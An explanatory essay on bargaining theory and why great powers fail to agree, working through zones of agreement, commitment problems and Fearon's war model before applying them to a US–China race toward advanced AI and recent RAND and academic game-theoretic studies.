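# Why great powers fail to reach agreements: incompatible minimum terms, hidden information and promises that cannot be trusted

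## Minimum terms and the zone of agreement

Bargaining theory is the study of how parties whose interests partly conflict and partly overlap divide something between them, and why they sometimes fail to agree. Economists developed it to study prices, wages and lawsuits. Political scientists applied it to war, trade and arms control because quarrels between great powers (the few states strong enough to threaten one another seriously) are similar. Each government wants more of whatever is in dispute, but a fight would usually leave both worse off. Muthoo (2000) lists both the sale of a house and a territorial dispute that may end in war among the questions for the theory to answer.

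### A house and a strip of land

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. To extend the example, suppose the seller already has a firm offer of $15,000 from somebody else. That offer is her *outside option*, what she gets if the talks fail. It sets her *minimum terms* (textbooks say reservation value or reservation point), the worst agreement she would still prefer to her best alternative. She will take nothing below $15,000. The buyer's minimum terms are a maximum price, which is $20,000 if his only alternative is to go without the house. The prices from $15,000 to $20,000 make up the *zone of agreement*, the set of outcomes that meet every party's minimum terms.

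Any sale inside the zone produces a joint gain of $5,000, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. At $17,000 the seller is $2,000 better off than with her other offer and the buyer gains $3,000. At $19,000 she gains $4,000 and he gains $1,000. Both therefore want a deal, but they prefer different prices. Schelling saw that the haggling has no obvious place to stop, because wherever the price settles, at least one of the two would have conceded more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it.

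Minimum terms change when outside options change. If the buyer finds a second house that would leave him $2,000 better off, his ceiling for the first one drops to $18,000. If instead the seller's other offer rises to $21,000, the zone disappears, because her minimum is now higher than the most he will pay. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching sheet from MIT, calls this a negative bargaining range and says the parties will not settle unless someone's reservation point changes. If the zone is empty even though the parties know each other's minimum terms, the dispute is a *deadlock*. The buyer and seller are then right to stop negotiating, and the house goes to the bidder who will pay the most for it.

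*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives an example with $100 at stake, which can stand for a strip of land worth 100 to each of two states. Either state can go to war, which costs each of them 20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole strip. War is therefore worth an average of 30 to each state (half of 100, less 20). If neither state minds risk, neither should accept less than 30 in negotiations, and any division that gives state A between 30 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would.

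### What a government says, would accept and could promise

Schelling's buyer is willing to pay up to $20,000 but tells the seller that he will go no higher than $16,000. His *real* minimum terms are $20,000, and his *stated* minimum terms are $16,000. If the seller would accept no less than $17,000, anyone who believed the buyer would conclude that no sale was possible, even though any price from $17,000 to $20,000 would be acceptable to both.

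Governments both overstate and understate their terms. Fearon notes that a state may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions or discourage later challenges. It may also understate that willingness to avoid looking like the aggressor. A published demand is therefore weak evidence of where the zone of agreement lies. It is also weak evidence of the government's underlying aims. Rowe distinguishes a party's position, which is what it says it must have, from its interest, which is the reason it wants it. There may be several ways to serve the same interest.

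A negotiator can sometimes change his real terms to match his stated ones. Schelling's buyer might make an enforceable bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house, and forfeit $5,000 if he does. He really would then turn down a price of $17,000.

Even when the parties' real terms overlap, a lasting deal requires each party to promise credibly that it will honour its side later, when it may be tempted not to. Schelling points out that a company's legal "right" to be sued allows it to borrow, because lenders can rely on the courts. He contrasts this with a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, and both would be better off, but once free the prisoner would have every reason to talk, and both know it. They face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit everyone but at least one party would later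 gain by breaking it. Great powers have no court above them, so their deals have to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep them even without an outside authority to punish a breach.

When Finland refused Soviet demands in 1939, the Soviet position was a claim to some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, but the interest behind it, as far as Fearon can judge, was the defence of Leningrad in a European war. Giving up the islands would have been a small loss compared with fighting. But the Finns had watched what Stalin had just done to the Baltic states and did not believe he would stop at the islands, and the Winter War followed. On this account, a division acceptable to both sides may well have existed, but Stalin could not credibly promise to respect it afterwards. Fearon offers this only as a possible cause. Elsewhere in the same article he mentions Finland as a small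 state that may have fought a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, which is a different explanation and would need different evidence.

### Deadlock, or a deal that both sides missed

The idea that enemies bargain with each other was slow to gain acceptance. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Even enemies share an interest in avoiding outcomes that are worse for both, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, who had been a Marxist economist in the 1930s and later a British defence minister. Strachey told him that he had not understood that such a conflict could exist until he read the book. Schelling also named Howard Raiffa as one of the few game theorists who had moved the theory towards practical use.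 Raiffa's 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation* introduced the term "zone of agreement", according to Think Insights' *The ZOPA Strategy*.

The zone may still be empty for two particular states. Many historians have thought that it often is, and so have many realists, who explain world politics by the struggle for power and security among states with no authority over them. In their view, leaders wanted many of the wars they fought because they saw war as a costly but worthwhile gamble, and no settlement existed that both sides would have preferred. Fearon cites *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, as an influential statement of this assumption. According to *The Deterrence Project*, Snyder and Diesing tested their theories of international crisis on sixteen case studies.

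Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, made deadlock the default diagnosis of conflict. If the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control, he wrote, conflict is inevitable and "cooperation" has no meaning. An analyst who sees conflict should therefore suspect that the two sides have no common interest before asking why they failed to realise one. Oye compared this to the medical rule that a doctor who hears hoofbeats should think of horses before zebras.

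Fearon replies that war destroys lives and wealth whoever wins, so both sides would have done better to agree on the same result without fighting, and they know this beforehand. War differs in this way from the land sale, where the zone of agreement could vanish because a new bidder brought fresh money. Two states that go to war fight over the same 100 they could have divided, and destroy 40 of it. What they can expect from war totals 60 between them, so some division of the full 100 would give each of them more. Fearon proves a general version with a short formula. If he is right, showing that war looked attractive to one or both governments explains little without also showing what kept them from a settlement that each would have liked better.

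The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Oye's deadlock compares two options, racing and arms control. Two governments might prefer racing to one particular treaty but still prefer a different treaty, or the same one with a payment attached, to racing. Fearon's result depends on such additional options being available. He accepts that the zone of agreement can disappear if the stakes cannot be finely divided, or if a leader enjoys gambling with the state's survival, and he suggests Hitler as a possible case of the latter. The result also requires that the alternative to agreement wastes something, as war plainly does. A state that is comfortable with the status quo, or expects to gain from an arms race, may have minimum terms that its rival cannot meet. Deadlock therefore remains possible, but anyone who diagnoses it has to show why no deal could have been better for both sides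 than the conflict, and a record of failed talks does not show that.

Eleven years later, Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that because fighting is destructive, there is room for a deal even over stakes that nobody can divide and even between leaders who like risk. In those cases, the obstacle is that one side or the other would not abide by the deal. Fearon had given three coherent explanations for war between rational states: hidden information, commitment problems and, with less conviction, indivisible stakes. Powell treats the last as a commitment problem. He also warned against overemphasizing hidden information, since Britain in 1939 grew less willing to settle with Germany as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. From outside, a dispute like that looks exactly like deadlock, but a way to make promises hold would help with a commitment problem and would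 do nothing for an empty zone of agreement.

### The state as one person

The argument so far has treated each state as a *unitary rational actor*. "Unitary" means that the same actor decides on war, receives the gains and bears the losses. "Rational" means that this actor ranks the possible outcomes consistently and chooses the course it expects to serve it best. A rational state can still be unwise, greedy or warlike, and it can guess wrong. Schelling defended the assumption as productive for building theory, but allowed that the results might prove "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature".

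Suppose that, in the land example, each ruler bears only 2 of the 20 that war costs, because soldiers and taxpayers bear the rest, and gains standing at home worth 5 from fighting. War is now worth 53 to each ruler (50, less 2, plus 5). The rulers cannot agree, because each insists on at least 53 out of 100, even though their countries still have a zone of agreement from 30 to 70.

Fearon leaves such rulers out of his analysis, although he considers them a very important cause of war in practice. He also leaves out leaders whose biases blind them to the costs. Powell adds a domestic version of the commitment problem, in which factions inside a state cannot trust one another to keep to a division of power or wealth, and the result is a war that two unified states would have avoided. Fearon notes that even the common case of a leader staking his political future on a public threat falls outside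 the strict assumption that a state is a single actor, because it requires an audience separate from the leader.

Fearon defended the simplification by arguing that nobody can say how much of a war to blame on folly or domestic politics without first knowing what sensible, unified states would have done. That seems fair, but he found a problem when he applied the test to his own theory. If secret military strength were a common cause of miscalculation, a rational leader who met an unexpectedly stubborn rival should conclude that his own chances of victory were lower than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. Leaders do often revise their view of a rival's *resolve*, its willingness to endure the harm of conflict over the stakes. He took this contrast as a hint that limits on human reasoning may cause more disagreements about who would win than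 secret military strength does.

### What can stand in the way

The explanation for a failed agreement starts with each side's outside option, which is what it expects to get without a deal. The argument that the two sides missed a deal assumes that conflict leaves both worse off, but a state that expects to win a race for a new technology may not see the race as harmful to itself. Even if a zone of agreement exists, the stakes may be indivisible, like a throne, and the sides may have nothing else to trade as compensation. Rivals may also hide their minimum terms and bluff about them. Leaders may draw red lines in public and then find, as Schelling warned, that they have committed themselves to more than the other side can concede.

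Other obstacles concern what happens after a deal is signed. A state that is growing stronger relative to its rival may be unable to promise credibly that it will not use its new strength to reopen the terms. The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so great that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Advanced AI might conceivably provide such a lead. Keeping the peace also costs money. Powell observes that a state may prefer a war now to paying for deterrence indefinitely. Inspections cost money too, and they expose some secrets. Two rivals may also be able to settle everything between themselves but still hold back because a third power has not signed. Oye expected cooperation to become harder as the number of parties grew.

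## Why a costly conflict should leave room for a deal

Fearon's formula generalizes the land example. The stakes total 1, of which state A gets x and state B gets 1 − x. If the two fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both in the same units as the stakes.

### From the value of a war to the zone of agreement

War offers A a chance p of getting 1 and a chance 1 − p of getting 0, less the cost of fighting. Its average value to A is therefore

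p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA.

B wins with probability 1 − p, so the value of war to B is 1 − p − cB. In *Applications*, lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023), p can also stand for the share of the land that A expects to hold after the war. The arithmetic is the same, so the result does not depend on wars ending in total victory.

A accepts any division that gives it at least its value for war, which means x ≥ p − cA. B compares the 1 − x it would keep with its own value for war and accepts if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p − cB, or, rearranged, x ≤ p + cB. The zone of agreement therefore runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is

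(p + cB) − (p − cA) = cA + cB.

The odds of victory cancel out, and only the costs remain.

If p = 0.6, cA = 0.10 and cB = 0.15, war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. A therefore needs at least 0.50 of the land, and B can concede up to 0.75. If they agree that A gets 0.60 and B keeps 0.40, each side has for certain the share it would have won on average by fighting. A also avoids losing 0.10 to the war, and B avoids losing 0.15.

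Fearon's proof uses that division, x = p. It gives each side its average winnings from war without the costs of fighting, so both prefer it to war. Both also prefer any division that differs from p by less than the smaller of the two sides' costs. The proof also covers states that dislike risk, since such a state values a certain 60% of the land at least as highly as a 60% chance of all of it.

Dislike of risk widens the zone. Suppose each state's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so that half the land gives it about 71% of the satisfaction of having everything. With the same odds, and war costs of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B in units of satisfaction, A would accept a share as small as 0.25 and B would concede up to about 0.94. Even if war had no costs, both would prefer any division that gave A between 0.36 and 0.84 to fighting.

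A quicker way to check for a zone is to add up the two sides' minimum terms. A zone exists if and only if they total no more than the whole, which is 1. A's minimum is p − cA and B's is 1 − p − cB, so the total is 1 − cA − cB. In the example, 0.50 and 0.25 add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is what the two sides save by not fighting.

This sum test works for any outside option, provided that each party's minimum can be written as a share of the stakes. If A could secure 0.70 without a deal and B could secure 0.45, their minimums would total 1.15, so no division would satisfy both. A mediator who urged either party to be flexible would be asking it to accept less than it could get without a deal. For war to produce such a total, cA + cB would have to be negative, so at least one state would have to benefit from the fighting itself, apart from anything it won. Fearon allows for this only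 where states enjoy fighting for its own sake.

### What moves the zone and what widens it

A change in relative power moves the zone. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, both ends shift up by 0.20, to 0.70 and 0.95, and the width stays at 0.25. B has to accept much worse terms, but there is as much room for a deal as before.

Higher costs of war widen the bargaining zone. A higher cA lowers the least that A will accept, and a higher cB raises the most that B will concede. Doubling both costs widens the zone so that it runs from 0.40 to 0.90. But a state does not gain bargaining strength when its own cost of war rises. If only B's cost doubles, to 0.30, the least A will accept stays at 0.50, while the most B will concede rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The added deals are all worse for B than any it would have accepted before.

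These costs are fractions of the value of what is at stake, so they fall when the stakes are worth more. Suppose war would cost A $10 billion and B $15 billion, and the land is worth $100 billion to each. Then cA is 0.10 and cB is 0.15, as in the example. If prospectors find oil and the land becomes worth $1,000 billion, war would still cost the same, but cA falls to 0.01 and cB to 0.015, and the zone shrinks to the stretch between 0.59 and 0.615. The zone is still worth $25 billion, the combined cost of war, but its width as a fraction of the stakes is a tenth of what it was, so a small misjudgement of p could put an offer outside it. Fearon gives the opposite case, of two states with little to gain by beating each other. For them cA and cB are large even if neither expects much damage.

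The land may also matter more to one state than to the other. If only B values it at $1,000 billion, only cB drops, to 0.015, and the most B will concede falls from 0.75 to 0.615. B is no more likely to win, but it has more resolve, which in this formula means a low cost of war relative to the value of the prize.

### Large demands and unhappy states

If A is much stronger, with p = 0.9 and the original costs, it will accept nothing less than 0.80 of the land. B has one chance in ten of winning a war that would cost it 0.15, so fighting is worth −0.05 to B, and B would hand over all the land to avoid a war. The zone therefore runs from 0.80 to 1. The strength that raises A's minimum terms also lowers B's, so a large demand from a strong state does not by itself produce deadlock. B may reasonably think the terms unjust, but the formula only compares them with what B could expect from a war.

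A similar mistake is possible when one state would rather fight than leave things as they are. Suppose A holds 0.30 of the land. War is worth 0.50 to A, so it would gain 0.20 by attacking. But if B ceded 0.20 first, B would keep 0.50, twice what it could expect from the war.

Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, calls a state dissatisfied if it would do better by imposing a settlement than by bargaining without the threat of force. When two states already hold all the land between them, a dissatisfied state is one that prefers war to the existing division. At most one of them can be dissatisfied, because war is costly. In the example, A is dissatisfied if it holds less than 0.50, and B is dissatisfied if A holds more than 0.75. Neither has a reason to attack if A's share is between those two values.

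Scholars of international politics have long disagreed about whether peace is more likely when power is evenly balanced or when one side is clearly superior. Powell identifies two opposing effects. A stronger state demands more, which makes refusal more likely, but its weaker rival will concede more, which makes refusal less likely. In his model, where the states do not know each other's costs of fighting, the risk of war is lowest when the existing division is close to what a war would be expected to produce, rather than at any particular balance of power.

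Powell cites three statistical studies that disagree about whether an even balance of power is safer. Siverson and Tennefoss (1984) found that it is, Moul (1988) found the reverse, and Maoz (1983) found no significant relation. These mixed results are consistent with the idea that the gap between a state's power and its possessions is what matters, but they support it only weakly, because poor measures of power could also produce them.

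### Where in the zone a deal might fall

Every division from 0.50 to 0.75 is better than war for both states, but they disagree about which one to choose. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out conditions that a bargain between two equally skilled and fully informed people should meet. No other available deal should be better for both. Two people in symmetrical positions should gain equally. If some of the deals they did not choose become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. Nash proved that only one deal meets these conditions, whatever scale each person uses to score outcomes. That deal maximizes the product of the two people's gains over no agreement.

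In the example, this means choosing x to make (x − 0.50) × (0.75 − x) as large as possible. The product peaks halfway, at x = 0.625, where each side gains 0.125. In general, the formula is x = p + (cB − cA)/2, so the state that would suffer less from a war gets a share larger than its probability of winning. The gains are equal here because land, like money, passes from one side to the other without losing value. Nash also worked out a trade without money, in which Bill gives Jack a book, a bat and other goods in exchange for goods including a pen and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale.

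Nash left out the haggling. The economist Ariel Rubinstein put it back in 1982 with a model in which two sides take turns to make offers and every round of delay makes the prize worth less to them. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain the result, and a short calculation gives the core of it. Let v be the fraction of the prize that a side can get when it is its turn to propose, and let δ be today's value of 1 received one round later. A side that refuses an offer will be the proposer in the next round and get v then, which is worth δv now. The proposer therefore has to offer δv and keeps 1 − δv. So v = 1 − δv, which gives

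v = 1/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches half and half. If delay reduces the prize's value to B twice as fast as its value to A, and offers follow each other quickly, A, the more patient side, gets two-thirds. In all these cases the first offer succeeds, because both sides can work out where further haggling would lead. The split changes greatly if each side instead pays a small fixed sum for every round, with the side that pays less taking all or nearly all of the prize.

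Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected the two approaches by showing that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. That pressure can come from impatience or from a risk that the talks will break down, and the risk of breakdown is the natural case for a crisis. If each refusal carries a small chance of a war that neither side chose, A and B should settle close to 0.625.

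The prediction changes if war comes only when a government chooses it. The states can then live with the existing division while they talk, and A's option of fighting for 0.50 only sets the minimum A will accept. Powell finds that, with complete information, B offers a dissatisfied A exactly its value for war. A gets 0.50, and B keeps everything the two save by not fighting. Fearon's own bargaining model gives the result at the opposite end of the zone. A seizes land and B must accept the loss or go to war, so A takes 0.75. The same odds and costs can thus support 0.50, 0.625 or 0.75, depending on what each state can do while there is no agreement.

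Economists often treat outside options as the starting point from which bargainers split the gains. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this method with the prediction that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would really leave to take it. The results supported the second prediction. The subjects were not governments, but the finding plausibly applies to the land dispute. If A already holds 0.60, its ability to win an average of 0.50 by fighting gives it no leverage to demand more.

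### What the result assumes

The result fails as a forecast, because it implies that states will divide things roughly in line with their power and never fight, and they do fight. It is useful for narrowing the search for causes. If two states that each act as one rational person go to war, either one of the assumptions behind the result has failed, or there was a zone of deals that both preferred to war and something kept them from settling inside it, such as one side not knowing what fighting would cost the other. Fearon states three of the assumptions outright and thinks none of them especially demanding: there is a single true p, leaders either dislike risk or are neutral towards it, and the stakes are divisible. The other three assumptions are built into the set-up.

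- There is one true p, and both states reason from it. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, they will insist on 0.50 and 0.55, which is more than the whole. A zone still exists, but their conflicting estimates hide it.
- The stakes can be split finely enough for some division to land inside the zone. If A could have only nothing, 0.40 or everything, no available settlement would fall between 0.50 and 0.75.
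- Neither leader has a taste for gambling. If satisfaction rose with the square of a state's share, so that half the land was worth only a quarter as much as all of it, A would hold out for about 0.71 and B for 0.50, and the zone would be empty.
- Only two parties have a say. A third state may bring minimum terms of its own, which go into the sum. It also makes the outcome harder to predict. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player version of Rubinstein's game in which, if the players are patient enough, any division at all can be the result.
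- The deal holds. If p is about to rise to 0.9, A will soon be able to insist on 0.80, and B has little reason to trust a promise that A will stay content with 0.625.
- Conflict wastes value, so that cA + cB is greater than zero. War meets this condition, but another alternative to a deal may not, and the minimum terms can then add up to more than 1 even when both sides have judged everything correctly.

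## When the alternative to a deal is a race in AI

If the United States and China reach no agreement on artificial intelligence, their companies will most likely keep building stronger systems as fast as they can. Each government's outside option is therefore a continued race, not a war. A race may not meet the last condition on the list above, that conflict wastes value, because it also yields products that sell, new drugs and mathematical proofs. A government that expects no accident may see little waste in the race. If both governments see it that way, there may be no deal that both prefer to racing.

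Writers on the AI race usually place the finish line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Others place it at artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed people at nearly all of that work.

### What racing is worth

A small model, invented for illustration, shows when a failure to agree is a missed deal and when it is deadlock. States A and B compete for stakes of 1, which now stand for the income and influence that go to the leader in AI. A wins the race with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. With probability r, the race ends in a disaster that hits both, such as the loss of control over a powerful system. Neither state then gets the stakes, and each loses a further D. Fast development also brings each state a net gain g over slow development, which is the value of earlier products and discoveries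 minus the extra spending, and can be negative.

Racing is then worth (1 − r)q − rD + g to A and (1 − r)(1 − q) − rD + g to B. These are their minimum terms for an agreement to slow down and share the stakes.

Suppose q = 0.7, so that A is ahead. If both states put the chance of disaster at 10%, with D = 1 and g = −0.05, A's minimum is 0.63 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.48 and B's is 0.27 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.12. These total 0.60, so any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.88 is better for both than racing. Now suppose both think the race is profitable and carries no risk of disaster, with r = 0 and g = 0.1. A's minimum rises to 0.8 and B's to 0.4. These total 1.2, more than the 1 available to divide, so the two states deadlock even though neither is bluffing, misinformed or untrustworthy.

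In general the two minimums add up to 1 + 2g − r(1 + 2D), so a zone of agreement exists when

r(1 + 2D) ≥ 2g.

The left side is the
 combined loss the two states can expect from a disaster, and the right side is their combined gain from speed. The lead, q, cancels out, as the odds of victory did in the formula for war, so a lead that both states agree on affects only which of them gets the better terms.

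The race model uses Fearon's formula with different costs. A's cost of conflict is r(q + D) − g and B's is r(1 − q + D) − g. In the first case the costs are 0.22 for A and 0.18 for B, and in the second they are −0.10 each. The costs of a race can be negative if states benefit enough from the products it yields, whereas the costs of a war could be negative only if states enjoyed the fighting.

With D = 1 and g = 0.1, the states' shared estimate of r has to reach about 7% (0.2 divided by 3) before any deal is possible. At 5% their minimums total 1.05, and at 10% they total 0.90. The threshold depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. If each state would lose ten times the value of the stakes, a risk of 1% would be enough.

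The two governments need not agree about the danger. If B thinks the race carries no risk, it insists on 0.4, and A will accept the remaining 0.6 only if it puts r at almost 12% or more. A then gives up a 70% chance of the whole prize for a certain 60% of it, so the more frightened state makes the concession needed for a slowdown. If A sees no danger instead, B has to put r at about 15% or more for a deal to be possible.

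### Deadlock, prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Most authors who model the race leave out how the prize would be divided. They study only whether each state races or holds back, a choice that can produce three different games.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, both states would rather hold back together than race together, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a *stag hunt*, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In Oye's *deadlock*, both states would rather race than hold back together.

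A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, connects all three obstacles to agreement to the chance that the winner loses control of its artificial superintelligence (ASI). If neither side builds ASI, both get 0. If one side builds it alone, that side wins unless it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. A side expects to gain from building alone only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + M), where W is the value of winning and M is the harm of the catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That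 figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

In its basic version the post sets the winner's gain equal to the loser's loss, which rules out deadlock. A note relaxes this assumption. If winning is worth 1, losing costs 0.5 and catastrophe costs 9, the payoffs work out as follows, with 0 for mutual restraint:

| Chance of catastrophe | Each state's payoff if both race | Payoff to a state that races alone | Game |
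|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.90 | Deadlock |
| 5% | −0.21 | 0.50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −1.14 | −0.50 | Stag hunt |

The game changes at about 2.7% and again at 10%. The two states might race in all three rows, but the remedies differ. At 1% no deal is possible, because racing leaves the states jointly better off. At 5% a zone of agreement exists, but each state would gain by cheating, so they face a commitment problem. At 15% an agreement is self-enforcing once each state is confident that the other is keeping it.

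A further note in the post allows one side to be the favourite, and the game can then be deadlock for that side alone. Such cases look more hopeless than they are when the only options considered are racing and an equal pause. In the race model, suppose q = 0.7, D = 1 and g = −0.05, and r falls to 5%. A's minimum is now 0.565 and B's is 0.185. A would refuse to pause on equal terms, but both states would rather accept a deal that gave A 0.6 than race.

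### The RAND studies

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The winner gets a payoff W and the other gets a smaller payoff L. If one country keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates, its chance of winning is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

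A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(W − L). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game has the payoffs of a stag hunt, which the study calls a coordination game. If W = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.25, the better odds are worth 2. With c = 1, mutual restraint gives each country 6 and a mutual race gives each 5. A country that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3, so both accelerate. With c = 3, accelerating alone yields 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so neither country has a reason to move first.

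In both cases mutual restraint beats a mutual race by exactly c. Abraham and colleagues assume that c is greater than zero, so their one-round game cannot produce deadlock. Its results concern whether two states will keep a deal, and they cannot show that a deal worth keeping exists because the game assumes that one does.

The study's second version brings the missing possibility back. AGI now arrives at an unpredictable time, and until it does each round pays the countries something for ordinary progress. Let s be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Countries that have each fixed on one pace will stay with the baseline if

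((1 − s)/s) × [(0.5 − x)(W − L) − c] < C − F,

where C is what each earns in a round of mutual restraint and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone. With c = 1 in the example, the square bracket equals 1. If s is 0.9, restraint has to pay 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If s is 0.5, it has to pay 1 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI looks close.

The set-up allows mutual acceleration to give each country more per round than mutual restraint before the eventual loss of 1. If s is 0.9 and the difference is over 0.11 per round, the interim gains outweigh the loss, and both countries prefer to race. These gains play the same role as g in the illustrative model.

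The other RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives the United States and China more hostile options. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in a single round both countries choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only in a further extension, in which shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control accumulate.

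The two studies therefore disagree about the effect of repetition. Abraham and colleagues find that it can support restraint, because a country that accelerates today can expect its rival to accelerate in every later round. Root finds that it makes matters worse. The weapons may explain the difference, since the threat of later punishment does little to deter a cheater that may soon be too strong to punish.

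### Why the models disagree

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing to ASI are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions. They argue that a technology that could overpower a nuclear-armed state would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home.

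Their payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses the last two numbers, but their text describes this version.) They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which supports their claim that inspection could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In the stag-hunt version of the RAND example, a state would need to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also reaches a stag hunt by treating racing as dangerous even for the winner, with payoffs of 5 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone.

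Katzke and Futerman also show why a state that fears losing control of ASI may still race to build it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, building is the safer choice. An agreement would change that choice only if it reduced the chance of China building an ASI to below 10%.

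*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a more pessimistic account of the same fear. In this 2025 paper, states race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because leading is still better than following. The paper calls this range of conditions the "suicide region" and predicts that voluntary pauses will fail there because they don't change the payoffs. A race with a negative value for both sides is the opposite of deadlock. In the illustrative model, with evenly matched states, r = 0.4, D = 1 and g = 0, racing is worth −0.1 to each, so any division of the stakes would be better for both. The paper is pessimistic because it doubts that states can hold one another to a deal. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because in their model a state that trusts its rival to hold back does not want to get ahead of it.

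That hope depends on their believing that winning alone would gain them little. A government that wanted dominance as well as survival might value winning alone at 15 instead of 2, which would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon gives a reason to value winning less. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear weapons, so even a state far ahead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

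A smaller prize does more to reduce cheating than to create a zone of agreement. In the blog post's model, halving the value of winning lowers the point at which the race becomes a stag hunt from 10% to about 5%. In the illustrative race model with g = 0.1, the same change slightly raises the danger needed for a deal, from about 7% to 8%. Only g can make racing profitable for the two states together, because the prize itself just passes from one to the other.

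In all of these models, greater speed means greater danger, but experts dispute this. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security, which raises r. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals have, which a fast and open race would shorten. If she is right, a deal to slow down is also risky, and the formula should include only the difference between the risk of racing and the risk of the deal. Brundage's view has more direct support, since he can point to companies that already cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but rivals in a hurry have reasons to hide their progress.

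It also matters whose estimate of the chance of disaster counts. The blog post cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. If both governments shared such an estimate, they would be above the 7% threshold in the illustrative model. But the heads of AI companies do not negotiate treaties, and a government could accept their estimate and still think its own engineers would do better.

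### How far ahead the United States is

Each government's view of q starts from the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The most recently measured gap is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time between that release and December 3.

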